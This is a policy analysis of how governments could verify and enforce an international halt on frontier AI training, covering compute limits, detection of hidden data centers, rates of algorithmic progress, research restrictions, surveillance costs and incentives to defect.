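| Access | What it can reveal | Who has to cooperate | Whose privacy it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction and large cooling equipment | Nobody | Mostly the site's owner |
| Utility records | Buildings with a large, steady power draw | Power companies | Every business that uses power in a similar way |
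| Sales and building records | Who bought chips or cooling equipment, and where a building could have hidden rooms | Suppliers, builders and permit offices | Lawful buyers and building owners |
| Informants and interviews | Sites with few outward signs | Workers, vendors and people close to them | Researchers, technicians, their colleagues and families |
| Short-notice inspections | Whether the building contains AI chips | The host government and the occupant | Everyone who works or keeps data there |

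Governments have long accepted satellite monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 let each side use its own monitoring technology and barred the other from interfering with it. Every other method in the table requires the host country to let someone question its citizens, look at their records or enter their buildings.

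Utility records can help find undeclared data centers because a data center draws power at nearly the same rate day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. At 10 megawatts, inspectors would have to tell a data center from a smelter, a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. At 1 megawatt, they would also have to rule out large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses, and at 100 kilowatts, mid-size businesses of all kinds, of which the United States has millions. The records work best together with satellite images, since a plain warehouse that draws 10 megawatts is worth inspecting. But a factory's hourly power use also shows when it is running and perhaps how much it makes, which its owner may not want a foreign inspector to know.

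Data centers need many specialized parts besides chips, so suppliers' sales records could help inspectors find hidden sites, according to Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Baker and colleagues also propose design checks like those the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out at nuclear facilities. These could make sure that a data center's builders had not left a hidden room for extra chips. Both methods work much better for large new buildings than for a few secondhand servers in an office. Small sites also employ fewer people and attract less attention, so they leave fewer records of any kind.

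Where there are no records, inspectors have to rely on people. Scher and colleagues would interview hardware vendors, technicians who install cooling systems, and AI researchers. They suggest that national leaders describe reporting hidden chips as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers someone who trains a model across tens of thousands of small sites. Technicians would have to visit every site, and the organizer could never be sure that all of them would stay quiet. This argument is convincing for such a large network, but much weaker for a single room of 16 chips that two loyal employees look after. It is also far riskier for a technician to report a site that their own government is hiding than one hidden by a private company.

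*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* goes further. Its proposals include searching financial data for signs of chip rentals or hiring, interviewing people close to researchers, and running sting operations to catch chip owners willing to rent to a secret project. With these methods, investigators would watch people more than buildings, and a researcher's friends and relatives might have to answer questions about her work.

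An inspection can establish whether a building contains a hidden cluster, but inspectors need to know which building to enter. MIRI would let the United States and China inspect sites at random or inspect particular sites they suspect. If one business building in 10,000 contained a hidden cluster, a thousand random inspections would have only about a 10% chance of finding one, and nearly all of them would disturb people who had done nothing wrong. Inspectors therefore need records or tips first, and a host government may still refuse to let them in. Scher and Thiergart note that some data centers run classified government networks, and their owners would object to a foreign visit even if the building contained no AI chips.

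### The 1963 test ban

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice when they negotiated a ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, where they might also spy. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven, according to Daley (2026) in *Proving the Negative*. Daley points out that no technical expert had worked out either number; each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept.

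The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work and about the wording of the treaty, and they never agreed on a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year avoided intrusive inspections by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which would have required such inspections, and both countries went on testing underground for decades.

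Governments could make the same trade in an AI halt by setting the limit high enough that only sites visible from outside could break it. They would then have to accept whatever developers could achieve with smaller runs, much as the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests. If they chose MIRI's limit instead, their inspectors would have a harder job than the inspectors Washington wanted in 1963. Governments could tell roughly where to look from a suspicious tremor, but a room with 16 H100s gives off no signal detectable from another country.

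## Lowering the limits as training gets cheaper

A high compute limit lets governments rely mostly on satellites, because only a large site can break it. That works only while training a dangerous model still takes a large site. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing, so a limit that was low enough when the halt began may be too high a few years later. Better chips also let each building do more computing, and developers are learning to split one training run among several sites.

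Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better methods require governments to lower the limit itself, whereas better chips and training over slow connections make the same limit harder to enforce, because the computing fits into smaller sites or can even come from consumer graphics cards.

### How fast training has been getting cheaper

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives a common estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The paper compared language models by how well they predict text, and separated the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. Scher and colleagues round the estimated rate to a threefold drop each year.

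Two other estimates are close to this one. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for cheaper chips and competition between sellers, they attribute about 3x a year to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this figure beside Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of 4x a year. Gundlach and colleagues' figure is based on the price of running models, not the cost of training them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

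MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate. For each level of ability, it tracks the models that reached that level with the least training compute so far, and it finds that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This measures how quickly others catch up with an ability somebody already has, and some of them may do so by training on a stronger model's output. The estimate therefore seems more relevant to a violator copying today's best models than to one trying to surpass them.

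Progress also comes in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from an older network design to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. They worry that another such jump might come with little warning. Governments could at least foresee a steady improvement of 3x a year.

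### A timetable for one limit

Suppose training a dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP today and a violator has one year to do it. The violator needs about 79,000 H100s, according to the formula used to set the limits. If the computing needed falls threefold each year, the violator needs about 26,000 after one year, 8,800 after two, 2,900 after three and 330 after five. The number drops below 10,000, the size at which satellite detection starts to fail, just before the end of the second year.

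| Rate of progress | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | Falls below 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the usual pace (1.3x a year) | 60,000 | 46,000 | 35,000 | 20,000 | 7.5 years |
| Halving every 14 months (1.8x) | 44,000 | 24,000 | 13,000 | 4,100 | 3.5 years |
| **3x a year** | **26,000** | **8,800** | **2,900** | **330** | **1.9 years** |
| Halving every 5 months (5.3x) | 15,000 | 2,800 | 540 | 19 | 1.2 years |

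After five years, the two ends of the historical range differ by a factor of about 200, so nobody can yet say which sites inspectors would have to watch by then. But even at the slow end, satellite monitoring would be enough for only three and a half years. At MIRI's catch-up rates of 16x to 60x, it would be enough for six to nine months.

The table leaves out improvements in chips, which let a site do the same work with less power and cooling. If hidden sites improved as fast as Epoch AI expects Google's Omaha data center to, a violator's site could fall below 10 megawatts, the threshold for satellite detection, in about 15 months instead of 23. But the violator would need new chips, which governments can track from the factory.

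Splitting up the run could bring the date forward again. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained in a distributed run. A secret run today would still be far larger than that one. With clusters of 5,000 chips, the size in Scher and Thiergart's example, a violator would need 16 sites now, six after a year, two after two years and one after three. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. Fewer sites also mean fewer technicians who might report the project.

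A six-month pause avoids nearly all of this, because a violator who waits for better methods also loses training time. Even if methods improved 60x a year, a violator who waited three months would need about 114,000 H100s to finish in the remaining three, compared with 159,000 if they started on the first day. At 3x a year, waiting would increase the number of H100s needed.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, looks at the same trend from the violator's side. Suppose the leading developer stops and a violator with less computing carries on. If the computing needed halves every 8 months, the time to catch up is:

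months to catch up = 8 × log2(leader's computing ÷ violator's computing)

A violator with 10% of the leader's computing needs 3.3 halvings to catch up, which take a little over two years. With 1%, it needs 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years. These figures assume that the violator uses all its computing as efficiently as the leader did and that methods keep improving at the rate they did before the halt. When the violator catches up, it has only matched models that already existed when the halt began, but it can then keep improving its models while everyone else observes the halt.

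### Would methods keep improving during a halt?

Some methods help only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a new design that saves 10% of the computing in a small run but 75% in a run 100,000 times larger. If many methods work like this, a small secret cluster would gain less from them than the timetable suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides some evidence for this. It found that, for models about as good as a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations it tested together reduced the computing needed by only a factor of 7.9 compared with the older design.

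In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with combinations of methods and data from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, these give about 44x in six years, or 1.9x a year, near the slow end of the historical range. Better data makes a halt harder to enforce because a violator can use an improved public dataset without inventing anything.

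These experiments used very little computing. Even 10^19 FLOP is 100,000 times below MIRI's limit, so the results may not apply to runs large enough to matter. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a result much closer to that limit. Magic, a start-up building AI coding agents, matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computing, for around $500,000. The run used between 1 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the computing of GPT-3's pretraining. MIRI's draft would allow a run of that size under monitoring. 16 H100s could complete it in six months to a year if they had enough memory.

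Magic then trained a model with ten times as much computing, roughly at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The model predicted text better than any openly available base model. Both comparisons suggest that MIRI's limit, set in 2025 to be below the leading models, already permits much more capable models than it did then. But they concern models before post-training, so they don't show that Magic could match a finished product for this price.

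Research needs computing too, because most new ideas fail and researchers have to test them. A halt that took away computing for experiments should therefore slow progress. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45

In this model, slowing progress to a quarter of its current pace with the same number of researchers would require cutting their computing to about 5% of its current level. If half the researchers also stopped, cutting it to 11% would be enough. The exponents describe growing companies, so they may not hold under such deep cuts, but they suggest that the slowest row of the timetable needs a severe halt. In the six-month case, companies could still run any experiment below 10^27 FLOP, and there is little reason to expect their methods to improve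 more slowly.

AI agents can replace some of the lost researchers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop the speedup from continuing.

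Tadepalli argues that Anthropic's computing for experiments also grew, and that counting this growth cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to under half. If he is right, a halt can slow research considerably by restricting that computing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds that the speed-up rules out the strongest claims that research cannot accelerate without more computing, but he thinks a shortage of computing could still slow research later. He also thinks progress might be much slower if training runs could not grow, because some new methods work only at a larger scale.

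Capabilities also depend on the size of training runs, so METR's estimate does not mean efficiency is improving twice as fast. If it were, the usual gain of 3x a year would become 9x, and the timetable would reach 10,000 chips in about 11 months. A halt that left existing models available would also leave them available as researchers. In Tadepalli's model, if agents did the work of four times as many researchers, governments would have to cut research computing to less than 1% to slow progress to a quarter.

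A halt with a high limit would probably have to lower it at least as fast as training has historically become cheaper. A low limit might not have to fall as fast, because it restricts the experiments that make training cheaper, but developers can break it from the first day at sites small enough to hide.

### What OpenAI's loss data add

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

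This does not mean that the computing needed for a given ability is now falling seven times as fast. Both more computing and better methods reduce loss, and a chart of loss against time cannot separate the two. The data also cover only one company, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a possible problem with how OpenAI compared older and newer models, which divide text into pieces differently. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from OpenAI's measurement method, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

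A less alarming explanation, from gw (2026), a user of the online forum LessWrong, in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, using the computing it had built up in the meantime. If so, the steep part of the curve may be a one-time catch-up, and the long-run rate would be slower than it suggests. This would still be worse news for anyone planning a halt, because researchers could save up ideas during the halt in the same way, and a secret project could apply them all in one run.

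An inspector who tracks only loss would also miss gains made after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

### How to lower the limits

Governments could leave the limit where it is. This would still slow AI down, because the computing used to train leading models has been growing 5x a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Training methods also improve 3x a year, so training becomes effectively 15 times more powerful each year. A fixed limit would stop the growth in computing but not the improvement in methods. That might be acceptable for a year or two, but in a longer halt, developers would eventually be able to train models with the dangerous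 capability legally.

To prevent this, the treaty could set a schedule of falling limits in advance. A schedule that starts at 10^27 FLOP and falls threefold each year would bring new owners under watch at each step:

| Years into the halt | Limit | Who newly comes under watch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 FLOP | Operators of the few dozen largest sites |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | Large cloud companies' medium-sized sites |
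| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Data centers of about 10 megawatts, several hundred or more |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | Smaller cloud firms and research computing centers, probably one or two thousand sites in all |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^24 | Universities, hospitals and start-ups with a few dozen servers, probably several thousand sites |

The site numbers are rough because they are based on old counts of data centers of all kinds. The schedule would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP after about six years and four months. By then, a halt that began with a few dozen sites would need nearly the same inspections as the open-ended case.

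With a schedule, owners know years ahead when inspectors will come, and governments don't have to renegotiate every reduction. But the drafter has to guess how fast methods will improve. If they actually improved 5.3x a year, the limit would be 17 times too high after five years. If the halt slowed progress to a quarter, the limit would be about 60 times lower than necessary, and inspectors would be watching thousands of owners needlessly.

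Reviewing the limit as new evidence comes in avoids that guess. Scher and colleagues let members change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and Carlsmith suggests designing the rules so that compute standards become stricter as algorithms improve. The reviews would have to be frequent. MIRI's draft has members review its terms every three years, and if the computing needed fell 3x a year, it would fall 27-fold between reviews.

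Reviewers would also need to know what the best current methods can do. The monitoring body could train a small test model each year using published methods, but this would miss methods that work only at large scale or that companies keep secret. Inspectors would have to examine the companies' training programs and experimental results to learn about those. Evidence-based reviews could therefore spare small owners some unnecessary inspections but would reveal more of the leading companies' trade secrets.

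Drafters could also limit the result of training instead of the computing used. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Such a limit is attractive because better methods would not make it outdated. A company that reached the forbidden loss with a tenth of the computing would still have to stop.

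Kaplan considers loss a useful research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica reports two of Anthropic's objections: companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which is hard to make safe, and could use the extra time to find better ways to train. Different companies' scores are also hard to compare. The bigger difficulty for enforcement is that inspectors can test only models they know about. A limit on loss might work well for declared sites, where inspectors would need access to unfinished models, but inspectors could not use it to work out how small an undeclared site they have to look for.

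Governments could also limit chip production. This would mostly require new monitoring at a few dozen plants, although the shortage would affect everyone who wanted more computing. A limit would keep denser chips away from hidden sites and might slow research, and the chips already hidden would gradually wear out. But these effects would not keep up with improvements in training methods. Even if half the chips in a hidden site failed every two years, the computing needed to train the banned model would fall ninefold in that time, assuming it fell threefold each year.

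The limit cannot keep falling forever. About 79 H100s can reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a year. If the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold each year, a single H100 could train an equally capable model in a year after about four years of such progress, and ordinary gaming computers could do so soon after. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they consider it "certainly not morally desirable" even if it were possible. To find a forbidden run on a personal computer, inspectors would have to see what its owner does with it, and the same machine holds private messages, photos and medical records. Their draft therefore also restricts research that reduces the compute needed for training, so that the limit never has to fall that far.

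## Restricting and monitoring AI research

In a long halt, governments have to keep lowering the compute limit, restrict the research that makes lower limits necessary, or do some of both. A six-month pause needs neither, whether its limit is 10^27 or 10^24 FLOP. The need for research restrictions therefore depends much more on a halt's length than on its breadth. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

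### Why a compute limit may not be enough

Scher and colleagues would restrict research from the start, although they concede that this is "normally a bad idea". Another 7.2x jump in efficiency like the transformer would cut the H100s needed for a dangerous one-year training run from 79,000 to about 11,000. An approach to AI other than today's large networks might also succeed, and it would probably need so much less computing that a FLOP limit might miss it completely. Scher and colleagues expect large savings are still possible, because people learn from much less data than current models do.

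Governments might have to restrict research as well as compute, because even a low compute limit would let researchers test many ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, based on the papers that introduced them. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of about 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s can do in under four days. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. One H100 could repeat all the experiments in the original 2017 transformer paper in a little over a day.

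These figures leave out failed experiments and most of the larger tests that show whether an idea still works in a big model. The computing used to develop new ideas has also been more than doubling every year, and at that rate the median innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that growth in computing, more than new ideas, may account for most of the measured progress. If so, a freeze on computing would slow progress by itself. But according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), some advances do not depend on scale, so researchers could keep improving models even if the world's computing stopped growing. During a halt, a small group with a few servers could probably find a good idea, but it would struggle to confirm that the idea works in a large model.

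### What the MIRI draft would ban

The draft covers research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, better AI chips and better ways to make them. An international office would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban, and it could extend the rules to other approaches to AI. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modeling, would stay legal.

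That line would be hard to draw. FlashAttention, one of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list, rearranges a standard calculation so that chips finish it faster with the same result. A hospital team could find a similar method while speeding up a program that reads X-rays, and an AI company could then use it to train a chatbot. The draft requires governments to set up a secure way to report such accidental discoveries. It also forbids them to assist banned research by funding, teaching or publishing it, so the hospital team might be unable to present its method at a conference.

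The number of people affected depends on who could make such a discovery. Scher and colleagues give rough estimates from 2025:

| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

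To get the figure of 5,000, they added up the contributors that six developers had listed for their models, 2,708 in all, and allowed for companies that publish no such list. Overall, they think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. This estimate seems more reliable for people who can build a frontier model than for people who might find a cheaper way to train one. A graduate student with access to eight H100s could find a cheaper method without ever working at a leading company.

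### How inspectors would check

Aaron Scher, the draft's lead author, examines how to verify such rules in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Some features of AI research help inspectors. Researchers must test their ideas on chips, and they need many chips to test the most promising ideas properly. Few people have the skills to advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited the best of them for a secret project. A ban would also deter many researchers and investors. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

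He lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance: eight for secret projects, twelve for organizations that have declared themselves, five for declared chips, and three for keeping methods and models from spreading. The table sorts some of them by what inspectors would look at.

| What inspectors watch | Examples | Existing practice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, lie detectors | The US securities regulator has paid whistleblowers over $2 billion since 2010 | Somebody has to know about the project and be willing to talk |
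| Organizations | Resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, AI that reviews all code | US nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978 | Secret organizations escape it |
| Plans and publications | Registration of research plans, review before publication | Ethics boards review research on human subjects in advance | Nobody can reliably predict what a line of research will lead to |
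| Computing | Review of training programs, screening of what people ask AI models | Cloud companies look for unauthorized cryptocurrency mining | Undeclared chips escape it |

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. For declared organizations, he prefers automated review of their code and AI use, which could show human inspectors only suspected violations. He also sees particular value in checking whether training programs on monitored clusters contain any new methods. A secret team might discover a method on a few hidden chips but need a large cluster to exploit it, and most large clusters would be monitored. This check seems less intrusive than most because inspectors examine a program when someone wants to run it and don't have to follow the people who wrote it.

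Scher considers whistleblowing minimally invasive and warns that governments could misuse some of the other mechanisms for political repression, but he does not say which is the most invasive. Lie detectors and a requirement to work in secure rooms without phones would probably be the harshest for researchers. US intelligence agencies already screen their staff with lie detectors, although scientists have not established that this works. Screening what people ask AI models would affect far more people, since it would cover everyone who uses a model on a monitored chip.

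### Watching what people study and say

Inspectors at a data center mostly look at machines, and even hidden machines use power and give off heat. A researcher working out a better training method at a whiteboard leaves no such trace. Scher points out that researchers usually record their ideas and experiments, so investigators with a search warrant could find evidence. But this evidence would be in notebooks, messages and drafts, mixed with the researcher's other thoughts. Even if investigators found nothing, they could not be sure she had no banned ideas.

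The rules would also change how scientists publish. Computer scientists often share unfinished work in public code repositories, and those in high-risk fields would have to stop. Scher thinks penalties could include prison, which might lead scientists in neighboring fields to avoid even permitted topics. A publication ban would make some violations harder to find. The International Atomic Energy Agency reads scientific papers for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and an AI monitoring body could do the same only if researchers kept publishing.

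Inspectors who read research also learn from it. Carlsmith warns that if some reviewers in an international safety review secretly worked for a rival government, that government could use what they read in its own secret program. A power meter does not create that risk, and automated code review would reduce it, provided both governments trusted the software.

### Limits on nuclear, biological and cryptographic research

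Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it, unless the government decides otherwise. In 1979, the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether this "born secret" rule violates free speech. Secrecy probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but nine countries now have them, and controls on uranium and plutonium have probably done more to keep that number low. Governments also funded an international center that, from 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills.

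Biologists have sometimes restricted their own research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, they agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, which ruled out some experiments with highly dangerous germs. Scientists largely followed them. But the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge bioweapons program for years after joining a treaty that banned such weapons and had no effective means of verification.

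Cryptography is the closest comparison to AI research because both consist mostly of mathematics and code. The United States controlled encryption as a military technology until 1996 and has imposed secrecy orders on hundreds of cryptography-related patents. Strong encryption spread anyway. PGP, an email encryption program, reached users abroad soon after its release in 1991. In 1996, a federal court ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment.

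Governments can track most of the chips needed to train a large model, which would give controls on AI research one advantage over the encryption rules. But for ideas that researchers can test on a few servers, the encryption rules are probably a better guide than the nuclear ones.

### When AI systems do the research

Counting human experts is a good guide only while humans do most of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase. In one experiment, Anthropic asked AI agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing,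 and designed every experiment themselves. Their result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and how to score it.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight research tasks. Each model decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. They recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the results of the best expert attempts with less than half the computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The tasks gave quick, clear feedback, which may make the models look better than they would in ordinary research. Each attempt had at most 40 hours on one H100, or about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of the amount at which MIRI's draft starts monitoring.

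Models do worse at judging which projects are worth starting. When Anthropic asked them to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals, the best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. Projects therefore still need people who can choose good research, but those people may need far fewer colleagues. A secret project that once needed hundreds of engineers might need only a handful, leaving fewer people who could reveal it.

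Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI systems can automate the work. Such a system might not need many chips. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so they could just about run one of these models as a researcher.

Scher thinks inspectors have one advantage, since closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. Governments could screen the work that models do on declared chips, or allow those chips to run only approved models. They could also try to keep new models from becoming good at AI research, for instance by limiting computer code to 5% of the training data. These measures would have to start early, because they would do little about a capable model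 running on hidden chips if its weights were already public.

### How complete the surveillance has to be

Carlsmith expects that a government that seriously tries to ban AI research at home would deter a lot of it. He thinks the main difficulty is proving to a rival that the research has stopped, because the rival cannot easily rule out a secret program run by the government itself. He thinks surveillance that could make everyone highly confident that no such program exists would be "extremely scary in itself" and much scarier than monitoring compute. Without that confidence, each government might continue its own research in secret because it expects the others to do so.

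This objection is convincing against a ban that has to catch every secret project. But a ban that only slowed research down could still be useful. Carlsmith himself thinks a large coalition could rely on compute limits for at least a few years, though he doubts this would work for decades.

A rough calculation supports the case for partial slowing. In Tadepalli's model of software progress, cutting research labor to 10% of its usual level slows progress to about 28% of its usual pace, even if researchers keep all their computing power. Cutting labor to 1% slows progress to about 8%. At the usual pace, satellites would start to miss a violator's site after about two years. If research effort fell as far as Scher guesses, this would happen after about 7 to 24 years.

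AI could cancel much of this gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much as they would without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If each remaining researcher did the work of four, the seven years would shrink to about three.

A government that only wanted to slow research could leave private notes and conversations alone. It could start by stopping the funding and publication of the most dangerous methods, as Scher and colleagues suggest. It could also reward whistleblowers and check training programs on monitored clusters. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so many would comply without close surveillance. Scientists would still lose some freedom to publish for as long as the halt lasted. A small secret team might also make another advance as large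 as the transformer. To allow for that possibility, governments could set the compute limit about seven times lower from the start, but they would then have to monitor more chip owners.

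## Keeping members from defecting and chips off the black market

Governments cannot watch every researcher and every server room, so a halt depends partly on how badly its members want to break it. Defection can be open, as when a government announces that it is leaving and starts training, or secret. In the simplest model, a party cheats in secret if:

expected gain > chance of getting caught × penalty

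A company that expects to earn $1 billion from a banned model and has a 20% chance of getting caught will cheat unless the penalty is above $5 billion. If better inspections raise that chance to 50%, the penalty only has to be above $2 billion. Governments can therefore make up for weaker inspections with harsher penalties, but only up to a point, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and a fine will not deter a nuclear power.

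### How the temptation grows

A company that cheats during a six-month pause gets its model a few months early. If it waits, it can train the same model legally, so it has little reason to risk a large penalty. In an open-ended halt, nobody knows when or whether training will become legal again.

Cheating also costs less each year as training methods improve, and the reward grows because rivals have stopped development. A six-month lead that would soon shrink if they kept improving instead lasts until they start again.

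Governments also change, and a 20-year halt would span five US presidential terms. If each new government in a member country had a one in five chance of deciding that the danger was exaggerated, the chance that at least one of five would decide this is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Under MIRI's draft, such a government could withdraw with 12 months' notice. It would have to help disable its AI clusters during those months, but it might refuse if it no longer believed in the danger.

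Suspicion can be as damaging as disbelief, since a government may start a secret program only because it thinks a rival already has one.

### Staying hidden year after year

Time also works against a secret project, because it has to stay hidden every year:

chance of getting caught within n years = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)^n

With a 20% yearly chance, inspectors would catch 11% of secret projects within six months, 67% within five years and 99% within 20. Nobody has measured the yearly chance for a secret AI project. It probably depends a great deal on how many people know about the project. Suppose each of them has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any year:

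| People who know | Caught within six months | Within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| 50 | 12% | 22% | 71% |
| 500 | 71% | 92% | Over 99% |

A yearly chance of about 20% is therefore plausible for a project with 50 insiders. If AI agents let five people do the same work, time helps inspectors much less.

The formula also assumes that every project is equally easy to find. Suppose half of all secret projects have a 38% yearly chance of discovery and the other half have 2%. The average is still 20% at first, but inspectors would catch only about 50% within five years, because the projects that survive the early years are mostly the well-hidden ones. And a violator who needs one year to train a dangerous model faces only one year's risk of being caught before finishing it, however long the halt lasts.

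A hidden stock of chips shrinks if the owner cannot replace the ones that fail. If 9% fail each year, about 62% still work after five years. When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted a run on 16,384 H100s about 220 times in 54 days, equivalent to roughly 9% of the chips a year. Some of those chips probably worked again after a reset, so permanent failures may be rarer. Epoch AI assumes that chips last three to six years, which would leave only 19% to 43% after five years if they failed at a steady rate. But companies also retire working chips when better ones come out, whereas a secret project would have to keep using them. The 9% figure therefore seems a fair guess for chips in constant use, though training methods that need less computing power would make up for such losses many times over.

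### When two rivals would both hold back

Many people assume that rival governments would cheat on a halt because they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other side does. Carlsmith thinks AI may be different, because a country that builds a dangerous system endangers itself too. In his example, two countries can rush to build superintelligence or hold back, and their choices lead to these risks of human extinction:

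| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 10% | 60% |
| **You rush** | 50% | 50% if you finish first |

If its rival rushes, a country should probably rush too, since finishing first lowers the risk of extinction and leaves that country in charge if people survive. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and leading the world may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who tries alone goes hungry, so each joins only if they expect the other to come.

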